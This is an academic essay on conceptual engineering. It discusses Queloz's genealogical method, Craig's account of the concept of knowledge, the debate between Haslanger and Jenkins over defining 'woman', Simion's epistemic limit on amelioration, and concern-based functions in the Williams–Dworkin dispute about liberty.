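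Queloz calls this structure self-effacing functionality. He states four conditions for it:

1. The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of those who engage in it.
2. Their motives for engaging in it do not depend on its being useful on a given occasion.
3. The practice would be unstable or ineffective if their motives did depend on that.
4. This is why they have the motives they have.

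Queuing meets only the first of these. Everyone in a queue can see what it is for, and queues work well even when people join them only for that reason. Loyalty to a group, in Queloz's example, meets all four. A member whose interests agree with the group's will do what it needs without being loyal, and a member who is loyal only for the benefits will desert once her interests and the group's diverge. But someone who learns that her loyalty helps the group can stay loyal, and may even feel more confident about it. Some other practices depend on participants not knowing what the practice does, such as one that benefits a few people at the expense of the majority who take part.

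We could not discover this structure by observing truthful people alone, because they already have motives of both kinds. We have to imagine a community in which everyone tells the truth only because it is useful, and ask whether the practice would last. The answer depends on how often liars can expect to escape detection. In a small group whose members meet every day and remember what they were told, fear of exposure alone might keep people honest, so Williams's argument is more convincing for large, loosely connected groups. The argument also supports only the claim that people need to *value* truthfulness for its own sake. Queloz notes that it is a further question whether truthfulness *is* valuable for its own sake, though Williams thinks it is.

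The argument matters to engineers because it shows that even if every concept has a function, its definition need not state that function. Suppose someone discovers that the point of truthfulness is to let people pool information, and proposes to redefine it as telling the truth whenever this helps the pool. People who lived by her definition would make exceptions whenever they could persuade themselves that this would do no harm, and they would pool information less well. Craig's story is a milder example. The concept of knowledge helps people to find good informants, but "good informant" is not a good definition of "knower".

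### Local needs

Friedrich Nietzsche complained that the "English genealogists" of morality leapt from prehistoric animals to modern gentlemen and ignored the history in between. His example was punishment. People have punished one another for so many purposes, each added to those before it, that he thought no one could now say exactly why we do it. A story that derived punishment from one timeless need would be too simple.

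Queloz accepts the complaint and builds it into the third step of the procedure. The genealogist starts with general needs because they are the easiest to overlook, then adds needs that historians say arose at particular times, as Williams did for the political concept of liberty. The old form of a concept may remain in use alongside the new one, or several concepts may come to share the function that one used to have.

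A concept can meet a general need while its present form also serves some group's objectionable interests. We may miss those interests if we look only at the need, or throw away something everyone needs if we look only at the interests. The old legal concept of rape exempted husbands, which served an objectionable interest, but the rest of it met a need that every community has.

Queloz describes a genealogy as a derivation of needs from other needs. People need information, so they need to pool it, so they need to be able to trust one another, so they need to value sincerity for its own sake. A longer derivation has more steps that could be wrong, but this can be an advantage, because a critic who doubts the conclusion can say which step she rejects. She would have much less to argue with if someone merely asserted that we need sincerity.

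### Needs and wishes

People call many things needs that they merely want, so the method requires a way to tell the two apart. In *Needs of the Mind*, Queloz (2026) makes needs, instead of functions, the starting point for judging concepts. He finds that the word "need" has long shifted between a subjective sense, meaning a want, and an objective sense, meaning something that a situation requires. Conceptual needs are objective. People have one when they lack a concept that their situation requires, so that their concepts no longer fit the world they have to deal with. Queloz calls this standard of fit "aptic". People may have a conceptual need without noticing it, and they may want a concept that they don't need.

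He proposes that a conceptual need arises from the combination of people's concerns, abilities and circumstances, and he calls a description of all three a need matrix. Craig's story fits this pattern. The inquirer wants to find out about the bear, she can talk but can't be in two places at once, and other people have seen things she hasn't. If we change one entry in the matrix, the need may disappear. Kusch and McKenna remark, for example, that omniscient creatures would have no use for a concept that picks out good informants.

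Queloz's own example is the concept of privacy. Suppose people want some control over what others learn about them. If neighbours can only look and listen, it may be enough to think of privacy as not being watched. But if shops and employers can store thousands of harmless observations and combine them into something revealing, a concept that covers only watching no longer suits people's circumstances, though their concern is the same. They need a different concept, whether or not anyone has asked for one.

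Queloz claims an advantage for starting from needs rather than from functions or goals. Functions are what existing concepts do, so an engineer who starts from them has to look backwards. An engineer who starts from people's goals will miss pressures that people are under but haven't noticed or chosen. But the claim that people have needs they are unaware of is easy to abuse, since any engineer could say that the public needs her concept and doesn't realize it. The matrix gives some protection, because she has to say which concern, abilities and circumstances produce the need, and others can check whether people have them. It gives no protection if the concern is bad.

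Identifying a need also takes some distance from the concepts we already have. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Adrian Moore. An ethnographer can understand the concept of the Sabbath, including what it forbids and why that matters to believers, without observing the Sabbath herself. Queloz thinks we should examine our own concepts in a similar way, understanding them from the inside while asking whether we have reason to live by them. In a later book he calls this an autoethnographic stance. He argues that the needs we discover when we take it give us reasons to adopt, keep or abandon a concept.

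### What a partly fictional story can show

Craig's inquirers are imaginary, and he says that they did not live in any period of history. The philosopher Miranda Fricker observed that stories about a state of nature are notorious for offering "a blank canvas" for philosophers' own preferences. Queloz (2018) reports in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* that Richard Rorty could not see how the fictional and historical parts of Williams's book were related.

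Kusch and McKenna reply that the story is a model, like those scientists build by leaving out details or assuming things they know to be false. Such a model can be judged by whether the process it describes is plausible and whether it gives the right results about the thing it models. Critics have already found faults in the plausibility of Craig's model. Williams objected to its assumption that people cooperate, and Fricker objected that both Craig and Williams ignore how social categories affect who counts as a good informant. An inquirer who has to rely on visible signs may go by someone's sex or accent and pass over the person who has the answer. Kusch and McKenna accept both criticisms and think that a genealogist can revise the model to meet them. If they are right, the canvas is not blank, because facts about how people behave limit what the genealogist can put on it.

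The second question is harder. Most of Craig's results are judgements about knowledge that philosophers had already published, and someone who knows which results to reach can keep adding pressures to the story until it produces them. Craig deserves credit for getting so many results from so few assumptions, but the model would be more impressive if it led us to something about the concept that nobody had noticed and that then turned out to be true.

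An engineer also wants to know whether the concept helps us. The model shows at most that a concept like ours would help people in a certain kind of situation, so the concept helps us only if we are sometimes in that situation. Craig wrote that the circumstances favouring the concept must still exist, since otherwise he would have no support for his claim about the concept as it is now. He regarded the state of nature as a kind of situation that occurs every day, whenever one person needs to learn something from another.

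We can confirm that without any fiction, and Fricker has come to think that we should drop the fiction. Her later work on blame begins with a real and typical case, in which someone tells a person who wronged them that he is at fault. She thinks the point of doing this is to bring their moral outlooks closer together, and she explains other kinds of blame, such as blaming oneself, as different ways of doing the same thing. Queloz replies that this method will not work for a practice like punishment, which no longer has a typical case. He adds that we can't tell from actual cases alone that a practice is self-effacing. These are good reasons to tell a story about punishment or truthfulness. The case for telling one about knowledge is weaker, because a typical case is easier to find, though Queloz thinks a genealogy is still useful there for relating the concept's many proposed functions to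 one another.

Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge is more basic than belief and that no one can analyse it, also objects that Craig starts from our need for true beliefs, as though this were more basic than our need for knowledge. Queloz answers that Craig can start from an inquirer who needs to get at the truth, and leave open whether she does so by believing or by knowing. But if Williamson is right, it is also hard to imagine a community without the concept of knowledge, because its members could hardly have the concepts of seeing, remembering or telling either. Queloz accepts this. On his reading, the order of events in the story is only the order in which the genealogist adds complications. The pressure to share information was there from the beginning, so there were probably never any people who had the concept of protoknowledge but not the concept of knowledge. The story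 explains why we find the full concept everywhere by showing that a simpler one would not have been enough.

Craig went further and claimed that the first concept survives as the core of ours. Kusch and McKenna doubt this. They point out that our species developed out of *Homo erectus*, but nobody thinks *Homo erectus* is the core or essence of a modern human being. If they are right, the need that comes first in a successful genealogy may not be the most important one the concept now meets.

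### Good informants or the end of inquiry

Other philosophers have made different proposals about what we use "knows" for. Klemens Kappel, Christoph Kelp and Patrick Rysiew think its central role is to signal that inquiry can stop. Others say we use it to assure people of something, to identify facts we can act on, to separate blameless from blameworthy conduct, or to honour the person who knows. They agree on the general method of asking what a concept is for, which Kappel defends in *On Saying that Someone Knows*.

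Whether a new definition improves on a concept can depend on which function the concept is taken to have. An engineer might propose that a person knows the answer to a question if and only if she is very reliably right about it and is ready to tell anyone who asks. If the function of the concept is to pick out good informants, this definition seems better than our present concept, because everyone it covers will help an inquirer, and Luigi no longer counts. If the function is to mark when inquiry may stop, the definition leaves out people it should cover. A detective who has established where the body is and has promised to keep the location secret can stop looking, so "knows" should apply to her, but the definition excludes her because she isn't ready to tell anyone who asks.

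A follower of Craig will object that this uses only the first half of his story. As people begin to act in groups, they need to be able to say that someone has the information even if he won't share it. The police, for example, need to be able to say that Luigi knows when they decide whether to keep questioning him. Once we include this need, Craig's account also counts against the definition. This is a good reply, but it shows that "picking out good informants" is too short a statement of the function to judge definitions by. An engineer who remembered only those words would approve a bad definition. And since both hypotheses now count against the definition, it can't help us choose between them.

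Even philosophers who accept Craig's account in full disagree about what it implies for the meaning of "knows". Suppose I have good but not conclusive evidence that Isla was at a party last night. I might offer myself as an informant over lunch but not in a statement to the police. This suggests that the standard for knowing depends on the speaker's situation, a view called contextualism. McKenna discusses the claim that Craig's account supports this view in *'Knowledge' ascriptions, social roles and semantics*. But if I hear that someone "knows" the bank is open, without knowing the speaker's standard, this recommendation of an informant is not much use to me. John MacFarlane concludes that people judge all such statements by the standard that matters to them now, which saves them from having to remember the old ones. A contextualist can answer that the old standards are worth remembering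 because we can use them to judge how far to rely on the informant. To settle the disagreement, we would need to know how hard it is for people to keep track of standards and how much they gain by it, and we can't work out either from Craig's hypothesis.

#### The genealogists' replies

One of Kusch and McKenna's replies to the rival hypotheses is that a concept can have more than one function. A Swiss Army knife is for cutting and for sawing, and neither function is more basic. Saying "I know what you are going through" is perhaps only an accidental use, like stirring a drink with a screwdriver. Marking the end of inquiry is too common to be accidental, so it may be a second proper function beside the one Craig describes.

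Kusch and McKenna also consider whether one function explains the other. If I find a good informant, I can stop inquiring, so perhaps the signal to stop is a by-product of Craig's function, flagging good informants. Rysiew argues the reverse, that pointing to someone who has the information is one way of signalling that inquiry can stop. Kusch and McKenna suggest that this favours Craig slightly, because people can stop inquiring without a general word for it but need a word to flag an informant to others. Michael Williams, however, thinks that people in Craig's simple community could get the information they need without any such word, just by asking the man in the tree. He thinks an explicit concept of knowledge becomes necessary only when people hold one another accountable for what they claim. The argument about flags therefore seems to me inconclusive at best.

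Some uses of "knows" appear to have nothing to do with informants. Mikkel Gerken imagines two friends discussing the history of science, and one says that in 1616 Galileo knew that the Earth orbits the Sun. Neither friend needs to be told that it does. Kusch and McKenna answer that we sometimes talk about who *was* a good informant for people in the past. This is reasonable, but a defender of the rival view could just as easily say that Galileo's inquiry was over. If each side can redescribe any example in its own terms, such examples will not settle which view is right.

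Finally, they reply that Craig wrote two books supporting his hypothesis, and that in 2018 nobody had developed a rival in comparable detail. They write, "The jury is out, and Craig's proposal is innocent". This more detailed development is a reason to take Craig's hypothesis seriously, but it is not evidence that the others are false, since a good hypothesis may have had less work done on it.

#### What evidence would decide

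Someone who thinks that "knows" marks the end of inquiry should next start from the need to stop inquiring and try to derive the features Craig derives, such as the exclusion of luck and variation in standards. If she could derive them with fewer assumptions, or more plausible ones, her hypothesis would be at least as good as his.

Kusch and McKenna also suggest looking at how children come to understand knowledge, and at anthropology and the history of languages. If children go through something like objectivisation, they should first apply "knows" to people who can tell them things, and only later to themselves or to people who keep secrets. If the word mainly serves to close questions, we might expect an early "I know" that means "you can stop telling me". But this evidence bears on Craig's hypothesis only if people really go through his stages. On Queloz's reading they don't, so results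 about children would neither refute the model nor do much to confirm it.

Queloz mentions that every language seems to have a word for "know", but this doesn't help in choosing, because people everywhere share information and have to stop looking for it at some point. Differences between communities would be more useful. If Craig is right, the concept should become more demanding as people recommend informants to a wider circle, so a community whose members rarely rely on outsiders should be more willing to count a lucky or barely adequate informant as a knower.

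The most direct evidence would come from cases where one of the two needs is met and the other is not. Imagine an engineer whom anyone could trust about the safety of a bridge, but who works under a rule that a second person must check everything. She is an excellent informant, yet the inquiry has to continue. If speakers readily say that she knows the bridge is safe, their use of "knows" depends on whether she is a good informant. If they hold back until the second check is done, it depends on whether the inquiry is finished.

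## Setting the purpose first: ameliorative analysis

A genealogist starts with a concept we already have and looks for the need behind it. Sally Haslanger instead decides what she wants a concept for, then looks for the concept that would serve that purpose best. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she called this an "analytical" project. Philosophers now usually call it ameliorative analysis, because it aims to improve our concepts.

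### Three projects

Haslanger points out that someone who asks "What is knowledge?" may be doing one of three things:

- In a *conceptual* project, she wants to know what our concept of knowledge is. She can find out by comparing general principles with her judgements about cases, and adjusting both until they agree.
- In a *descriptive* project, she wants to know what kind of thing, if any, we are tracking when we use the word. She studies the things people apply it to, usually by empirical methods. The kind may be social. For example, she could survey everything that has counted as a democracy, and ask whether some shared social arrangement explains why people grouped these cases together.
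- In an *analytical* or ameliorative project, she wants to know why we should have the concept at all, and which concept would do that work best.

The ameliorator gives some weight to ordinary usage and the facts, but neither is decisive. Haslanger writes that "the world by itself can't tell us what gender is", because we have to decide which phenomenon we need to think about. She believes her definitions pick out real social kinds, but she does not claim that people have been talking about these kinds all along.

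Haslanger argues that we can't treat stating truths as the purpose of all concepts, because truths are too easy to find. She could list any number of them about the objects around her without having a theory. A theory is a selection of truths that help to answer some question, so we can't judge its concepts without knowing the question. Often everyone involved already knows it, but when people argue at cross-purposes, as they often do about gender, they have to say what they want the theory for.

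### Haslanger's definition of "woman"

Haslanger wants concepts of gender and race that will help people fight injustice. She names four needs they should meet. They should help us identify and explain lasting inequalities between males and females, and between people of different colours, including cases where social forces are mistaken for biological ones. They should take account of differences within these groups, since sexism affects a rich white woman and a poor black woman differently. They should help us see where gender and race play a part in areas such as art, science and law. And they should take seriously the agency of women and people of colour, their capacity to act and to change their situation. The 2000 paper deals mainly with the first two needs.

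Her definition has three clauses. A person S is a woman if and only if:

1. Regularly and for the most part, people observe or imagine that S has certain bodily features, which they take as evidence of a female's biological role in reproduction.
2. Under the dominant ideology of S's society, having these features marks S as someone who ought to occupy certain kinds of social position. These positions are in fact subordinate, and the marking motivates and justifies S's being in one.
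3. The fact that S meets the first two conditions plays a role in S's systematic subordination, so that S's social position is oppressive along some dimension.

The first clause concerns what other people perceive or suppose. Someone can therefore be a woman without having a female body, and without feeling or acting as women are expected to. Haslanger adds "regularly and for the most part" because a person's gender can lapse in particular situations. Her parallel definition of *functioning as a woman* in a given context requires only that the conditions hold in that context.

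She uses "ideology" in the second clause to mean a widely accepted and mostly unstated picture of the world that people rely on to justify how they treat one another. People who accept such a picture may take the body as a sign of some deeper trait that supposedly makes women unfit for some position, even if they don't think reproduction itself does.

The third clause requires actual disadvantage in at least one respect, so a woman with a high income still counts if sexism harms her in other ways. The disadvantage must also depend on the presumed female body. Haslanger considers black men in the United States whom the police single out for violence because they are black and male. They are subordinate in that context, but they are not women, because their subordination depends on a male body. She says their society does not position them as men in that context either. Her definition of "man"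 has the same three clauses, with "male" for "female" and "privileged" for "subordinate".

Her account of race follows the same pattern. A group is a race in a given context if people there take its members' bodily features as evidence of ancestry in some region, and this helps put those members in a subordinate or privileged position. By this definition, the Italians and the Irish were once races in the United States but no longer are.

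The definition of "woman" serves its purpose by identifying something social that women of all times and cultures have in common, which some feminists had doubted was possible. According to Haslanger, a Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s are both at a disadvantage because of their presumed sex, although the disadvantages, and the reasons people give for them, may be quite different.

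The definition also implies that a female who is not subordinated because of her sex is not a woman. In a conceptual project, this would be a serious counterexample. Haslanger doubts that there are many such females but grants that there could be some. She replies that the definition is meant to capture a category for feminist politics, and that these females "are not the ones who matter" for that purpose. She even hopes that feminism will bring about a day when there are no more women, though there will still be females. To refute her, a critic has to show that the definition serves feminist purposes badly.

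### Jenkins's objection

In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) tries to show that. She focuses on trans women, whom she describes as people categorized as male at birth who later come to identify as women. She assumes, without arguing for it in the paper, that trans women are women. She then asks how Haslanger's definition applies to a trans woman in four situations.

| Situation | Does she function as a woman, on Haslanger's definition? |
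|---|---|
| She does not present herself as a woman, and others see her as a man | No |
| She presents herself as a woman, but others see a man pretending to be one | No, even if they subordinate her |
| Others accept her as a woman because they think she has female bodily features | Yes, if they subordinate her on that basis |
| Others accept her as a woman because that is how she wants to be treated, whatever her body is like | No, even if they subordinate her as a woman |

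Since *being* a woman requires functioning as one regularly and for the most part, the definition includes only those trans women who are in the third situation most of the time. Jenkins argues that Haslanger cannot defend excluding the others as she defended excluding females who are not oppressed, because trans women are severely oppressed and so matter for feminist purposes. Haslanger also said that a good account must take women's agency seriously, and Jenkins thinks this includes respecting the gender a woman identifies with. Jenkins concludes that the definition fails to serve its own purpose.

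Haslanger could reply that she is describing an oppressive system, not endorsing it, and that the system may be oppressive partly because it doesn't classify all trans women as women. Jenkins thinks this would be a good reply if Haslanger gave equal importance to another concept that included them. But Haslanger takes the core phenomenon to be gender as a social class, and explains other things people call gender, including gender identity, by their relation to it. Many trans women would therefore be women only in a secondary sense. Jenkins argues that if feminists organized around this definition, they would treat these women unjustly and lose their contributions to the movement.

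The other weak point in the objection is the inference that Haslanger's definition fails because it excludes some trans women. *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman" (2018)* complains that Jenkins does not explain why this exclusion conflicts with Haslanger's feminist aims, which the paper takes to be understanding and combating women's oppression. The paper tries to explain the conflict, arguing in part that people who deny trans identities reinforce cultural ideas that perpetuate transphobic violence.

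The complaint is partly fair. Jenkins does give reasons, but they depend on her assumption that trans women are women and on a broad reading of "agency". A critic who rejects either will not agree that the definition fails by Haslanger's own standard. The argument about violence depends less on how we read Haslanger, because it rests on a prediction about the effect of excluding people, and we could look for evidence of that effect.

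Jenkins thinks the mistake occurs when the inquirer decides whose purposes to consider, not in the ameliorative method itself. Haslanger speaks of what "we" want a concept for, and puts the word in quotation marks because the group may vary. If an inquirer considers only what white, middle-class feminists who are not trans need from the concept, she will leave out important goals before she begins.

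### Jenkins's two concepts

The obvious repair is to change the first clause, so that a woman is someone whom others subordinate because they believe she has a female gender identity. Jenkins considers this and rejects it. It still excludes the trans woman whom everyone takes for a man, since nobody attributes that identity to her. Any definition based on how others treat people will leave out someone whom others fail to recognize. She therefore proposes two concepts, and gives them equal standing:

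- S is *classed as a woman* in a context if and only if S is marked there as a target for subordination, on the basis of actual or imagined bodily features that people presume to be evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
- S has a *female gender identity* if and only if S has an internal "map" of a kind that would guide a person classed as a woman through the social or material conditions typical of that class in the context.

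The idea of a map comes from Haslanger's work on racial identity. A map is a person's sense, often habitual and unconscious, of which norms apply to her. In Jenkins's example, one woman would be embarrassed to have visible leg hair and another is happy to leave hers. Both are aware of a norm that people like them should remove it, although only one complies. A man with equally hairy legs is not breaking any norm he takes to apply to him. So a woman can have a female gender identity without accepting norms of femininity.

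Jenkins argues that feminists need both concepts to explain women's oppression. An employer who offers women lower salaries harms the people he classes as women, however they identify. A woman who has absorbed negative stereotypes about women's abilities may not apply for a leadership post, even if no one would have discriminated against her. We need the concept of identity to explain her decision and the concept of class to explain whom the employer targets. Jenkins therefore revises the ameliorator's question to "Which concept *or combination of concepts* would best serve our legitimate purposes?"

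She describes needing such a combination when she helped organize a Reclaim the Night march, a protest against violence against women. The organizers wanted the march to be for women only. They considered inviting everyone who felt affected by this violence, but that would have included many men who cared about its victims. They settled on inviting all "self-defining women", together with anyone else who experienced discrimination because people perceived them as female. The wording won unanimous agreement. This is good evidence that a single category can be inadequate for a practical purpose, but weaker evidence for Jenkins's exact definitions, since the organizers didn't need a theory of internal maps to write the invitation.

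She recommends using "woman" for people with a female gender identity and finding another phrase, such as "classed as a woman", for her other concept, the social class. Her reason is political, since using "woman" for the class while trans women remain marginalized would tend to make their marginalization worse. She thinks that in a society that respected trans women's identities, people could safely use the word for the class when discussing that subject. Haslanger had already said that she would give up the word if someone else was determined to have it.

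Jenkins's account should face the same test as Haslanger's. Jenkins claims that all trans women have a female gender identity in her sense, but she does not let self-description settle the matter. She imagines someone who thinks of herself as a woman and expresses her femininity by always wearing green socks, but is unaware of any norm that a society actually applies to women. On Jenkins's account, this person does not have a female gender identity. The same might be true of a trans woman whose habits and expectations still come mostly from years of being treated as a man. Jenkins could answer that a map may guide only some parts of life, for example through a sense that people should call her "she" or that her body should be different. That would probably include this trans woman, but it leaves unclear how much of a map is enough. If any trans woman has too little, Jenkins's account has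 the fault she found in Haslanger's.

### Simion's epistemic limit

Haslanger and Jenkins both let political purposes count in favour of a concept. Simion (2018), in *The ‘Should’ in Conceptual Engineering*, worries that this could leave us with concepts that represent the world less well. She argues that we may improve a concept even if nothing is wrong with it, but denies that every benefit is the right kind of reason to change it.

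Suppose that, through some strange chain of causes, excluding red deer from the concept "deer" would help bumblebees to live longer. Farmers would gain, because bumblebees pollinate crops. Simion thinks this would still be a bad reason to give up a useful biological concept. She compares it to an offer of a million dollars for believing that a bald man isn't bald. The money may give you every reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be a bad belief, because beliefs are for representing the world. She holds that concepts have the same function, and proposes that we should ameliorate a concept if and only if:

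1. there is all-things-considered reason to do so; and
2. doing so does not lead to epistemic loss, such as knowing less about the world.

Simion applies this even when the practical reason is more closely connected with the concept. Up to 90 per cent of roe deer die in their first year. In her example, laws on hunting and protection make their situation worse by treating them just like hardier deer. She would still not revise the biological concept to help them. She accepts that we could be permitted to revise a concept if millions of lives depended on it, but says the result would not be a better concept.

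An ameliorator can first deny that her proposal loses anything. Haslanger keeps the word "female" for the biological category, so biologists can still say everything they could before, and feminists can also describe a social position that had no clear name. Legislators could likewise protect roe deer by name without changing zoology. Simion finds it plausible that our present concept of a woman has bad social effects *because* it misrepresents what women are, in which case correcting it could satisfy her rule. But she says that we should not change the concept if it turns out to be epistemically faultless and still harms women.

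We can also explain the bumblebee case without her rule. Nobody uses the concept of a deer to help bumblebees, and a concept doesn't serve its function better just because changing it has an unrelated benefit. This explanation does not cover the roe deer, since lawmakers do use the concept to decide which animals to protect. But it is much less obvious in that case that protecting animals is the wrong kind of reason. Perhaps lawmakers should have one concept and biologists another.

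Simion anticipates this suggestion and gives three answers. First, a belief that a seriously ill patient forms by wishful thinking is defective even if it prolongs her life, so a local benefit does not make a representation good. Second, knowledge and other goals can also conflict within policy making, since people need to inquire there too. Third, using a word differently in one setting may not amount to engineering a concept, just as a family doesn't engineer one by calling a cup of tea a "deer". The third answer seems weak, because a wildlife law affects far more people than a family joke. The second is better, because officials do need to know which animals are in decline and why, but they could use the biologists' concept to find out.

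The most radical reply is that we should sometimes accept the epistemic loss. Simion considers the view that our concepts partly constitute social institutions such as money. If so, changing the concept changes the institution, and the new concept will fit the changed institution. Her rule then permits a revision for even a small benefit, such as a better price for tomatoes in New York, as long as nothing outweighs it. Podosky argues in *Ideology and normativity* that her rule cannot make sense of some important ameliorative projects. He says that engineers sometimes *aim* at epistemic loss, because thought and reality depend on each other.

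Same-sex marriage suggests how this could happen. Before the law recognized such marriages, someone who applied the legal concept of marriage to same-sex couples would have misdescribed their legal position. If enough people applied it this way, they might help to change the law and make the description true. Simion could say that the revised concept became better only once the law had changed. But campaigners needed the concept before the law changed, and under her rule they would have had to wait.

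### Purposes within social practices

In 2000, Haslanger began with a purpose that she and other feminists had chosen. In later work, she paid more attention to what concepts already do in social life. In *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019), she looked for a concept's system function, its contribution to a larger system, using marriage as her main example.

In the West, marriage has long regulated sexual intimacy, provided a private setting for raising children and created economic units. It has also had effects that the people who married may not have noticed. Haslanger draws on the economic historian Claudia Goldin's study of white working women in the United States between 1870 and the early 1920s. Most were unmarried and expected to leave their jobs when they married. They had little opportunity or reason to acquire skills that would bring better pay over a lifetime, and jobs with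 those prospects went to men. Marriage thus helped keep women and men in different kinds of work.

These are mostly effects of marriage itself, so they don't show that the *concept* of marriage is at fault. Couples could divide childcare differently without changing what "marriage" means. Haslanger responds to the effects on women's work by calling for changes in expectations and practices. However, she thinks the concept was a barrier for same-sex couples. Many people assumed that the legal and religious requirements for marriage also determined who could be married socially. Yet some same-sex couples were already living as married couples in communities that recognized them, and their relationships served some of the same social functions.

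On Haslanger's account, people could learn from this that their concept had drawn attention away from a wider group of couples. Attending to that group would help them manage intimacy and the care of children better, which would give them a reason to extend the concept. She offers this as a possible history, not a proven one. She adds that keeping the word "marriage", with its social, legal and religious associations, helped campaigners. If they had sought recognition only for "life partnerships", the struggle for equal rights would probably have taken longer. Whether they kept the same concept or changed the subject is a further question.

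She also distinguishes changing what a concept covers from improving our understanding of what it already covers. We might learn, for example, that poverty takes different forms depending on people's age or where they live, and respond to it better without changing who counts as poor. An engineer should therefore ask whether people need a new concept or only more knowledge.

Critics have more to check when a theorist studies the practice than when she simply chooses a purpose. If she says that same-sex couples serve the social functions of marriage, others can find out whether they raise children, share their income and look after each other. She may also discover effects she wouldn't have thought to include among her purposes. But, as with any system function, she can't learn from the practice which effects to promote, since a concept might work perfectly in a system that keeps women dependent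 on men.

### Arguing for the purpose

Haslanger says that a concept should serve our *legitimate* purposes, not just whatever purposes we happen to have, and that a theorist who takes over an ordinary word needs acceptable goals and justified values. But she finds it hard to state this condition in general terms, and in her later paper she deliberately offers no rule for deciding when to ameliorate.

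If she doesn't argue for the purpose, her opponents can use the method as easily as she can. Suppose a religious group wants marriage to bind men and women together for the sake of having children. Its members can state this purpose, describe a social system in which the traditional concept serves it, and conclude that the concept needs no revision. They may be right that the concept serves this purpose well, so someone who disagrees has to argue that the purpose does not justify excluding other couples.

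The dispute between Haslanger and Jenkins also depends on such an argument. Even if Jenkins has shown that Haslanger's definition conflicts with its purpose, changing either the definition or the purpose could remove the conflict. Haslanger could say that her only purpose was to explain how societies subordinate people because of their presumed sex. Her definition would serve that purpose well, and Jenkins keeps a shorter version of it for the same purpose. To show that feminists should want more from the concept of a woman, Jenkins has to rely on her claims about the harm of denying people's identities and about who belongs in the feminist movement. Those claims are moral and political, and we can't establish them by testing how well a definition serves a purpose.

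## Deciding which functions deserve to be served

Haslanger wants concepts to serve legitimate purposes but gives no general rule for telling which purposes are legitimate, and two recent accounts could supply one. Queloz looks at what a concept's users care about. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering: For What Matters*, look at what gives those users good reason to have the concept, which may be something they don't care about. Both accounts include their test of legitimacy in the definition of a function.

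### The authority problem

People who adopt a concept start to treat new kinds of facts as reasons. Someone who thinks in terms of blasphemy, for example, treats the fact that a joke is blasphemous as a reason not to tell it. She may wonder whether the joke is blasphemous, or whether that matters among friends. But she can also ask why anyone should think in terms of blasphemy at all. To answer that, she needs what Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, calls "reasons for reasons", meaning reasons to let reasons of this kind guide her.

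An engineer who proposes a concept owes such reasons to everyone she asks to use it. Queloz distinguishes this authority problem from the question, studied by Robert Brandom and others, of how using a concept makes people answerable for applying it correctly. You could accept Brandom's whole explanation of how the concept of blasphemy binds its users and still see no reason to use it yourself.

A concept's selected-effect function does not by itself give us a reason to use the concept, since people today may not want the effect that kept it in use. Queloz concedes that these effects often benefit us too, especially if nearly all humans have the concept. But then the present benefit is our reason for using it, and its history is only evidence of that benefit. System functions raise the same difficulty, because we still have to ask why anyone should want the system to have the capacity the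 concept contributes to.

Simion and Kelp think the engineer should aim for a designed function that will become a selected-effect function. But she then has to predict whether people will keep the concept for its intended effect. Queloz thinks she can only do this by considering what people care about now, so he starts with their present concerns.

### From a concern to a reason

By "concerns", Queloz means people's needs, interests, desires, projects, aims and aspirations. On his definition, a concept X has the concern-based function of producing an effect E, relative to a type of concern C, if and only if:

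1. the people who use X now have a concern of type C;
2. in favourable circumstances, applying X produces E; and
3. in favourable circumstances, producing E helps to satisfy that concern.

He adds a restriction that is not in the three clauses. A concern counts only if people would still endorse it on critical reflection.

His example is the concept of fire. We want to stay out of harm's way, and when we notice heat and smoke, the concept lets us conclude that there is a fire and keep our distance. The concept keeps this function even if we sometimes raise a false alarm, because the definition only concerns favourable circumstances. A concept can even have a concern-based function that it has never performed, provided that it would help people if they started to use it. An engineer can therefore look for the concern-based functions of a concept she has just invented, even though it has no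 history of selection.

Queloz argues from a concern to a reason as follows:

- You have concern C.
- You can satisfy C better by letting concept X guide you than by trying to satisfy C without X.
- Therefore, you have a reason to let X guide you.

The reason is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of using the concept but other reasons may outweigh it.

The second premise requires more than the definition does. Suppose some sailors have a concept of bad omens that often keeps them ashore before a storm. The concept helps satisfy their concern for safety, so it has a concern-based function. But if they would be safer ignoring omens and watching a barometer, that concern gives them no reason to keep the concept. An engineer who has found a concern-based function must still ask how well people could manage without the concept.

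### Liberty and the losing side

*The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz, 2023) reconstructs Williams's dispute with Dworkin about liberty. It began with Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that "total liberty for the wolves is death to the lambs". Dworkin agreed that liberty conflicts with equality if liberty means doing whatever you want without interference. He instead defined liberty as "that part of your freedom that government would do wrong to constrain", and explained it through equal rights, such as the right to free speech.

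Suppose a government taxes large inheritances to pay for schools in poor districts. An heir loses some of his freedom to use the family's money as he likes, but on Dworkin's conception he loses no liberty if the tax violates none of his rights, so the government has not sacrificed liberty for equality. Dworkin preferred concepts that fit together in this way partly because, if the values conflicted, governments would sometimes have to wrong some citizens whatever they did. He also thought integrity among our concepts was valuable in itself.

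As Williams insisted, redefining "liberty" does not change what the heir cares about, so he will still resent the tax. If officials answer that he has lost no liberty, they are telling him that he has misunderstood a word, which Williams thought was hardly "prudent, or citizenly, or respectful of their experience". Democracies depend on the consent of people who lose political arguments. Williams wanted a concept of liberty that would let the winners admit that a just decision had taken some liberty from the losers. Queloz adds that citizens who care about different things may all want to live together respectfully, which gives them all a reason to use such a concept.

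Under Dworkin's concept, the heir can still say that he has lost some freedom, but this loss gives him no political claim. The tidier concept therefore hides a real conflict only if such losses matter politically even when they violate no one's rights. Dworkin challenged his opponents to show, for each value, why the conception that produces the conflict is the right one. Williams's argument about consent is a good answer, but it relies partly on the prediction that the heir will accept the tax more readily if officials admit that they have reduced his liberty. He might instead conclude that he was right to oppose it.

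### Normative functions

Köhler and Veluwenkamp think the authority problem has two readings. On the "reflective endorsement" reading, an engineer must offer people reasons they could accept from their own point of view. On the "good reasons" reading, people must have good reasons to use the concept, even if they could never recognize those reasons. Concern-based functions solve the problem on the first reading, but Köhler and Veluwenkamp argue that only the second matters in deciding what to engineer a concept for.

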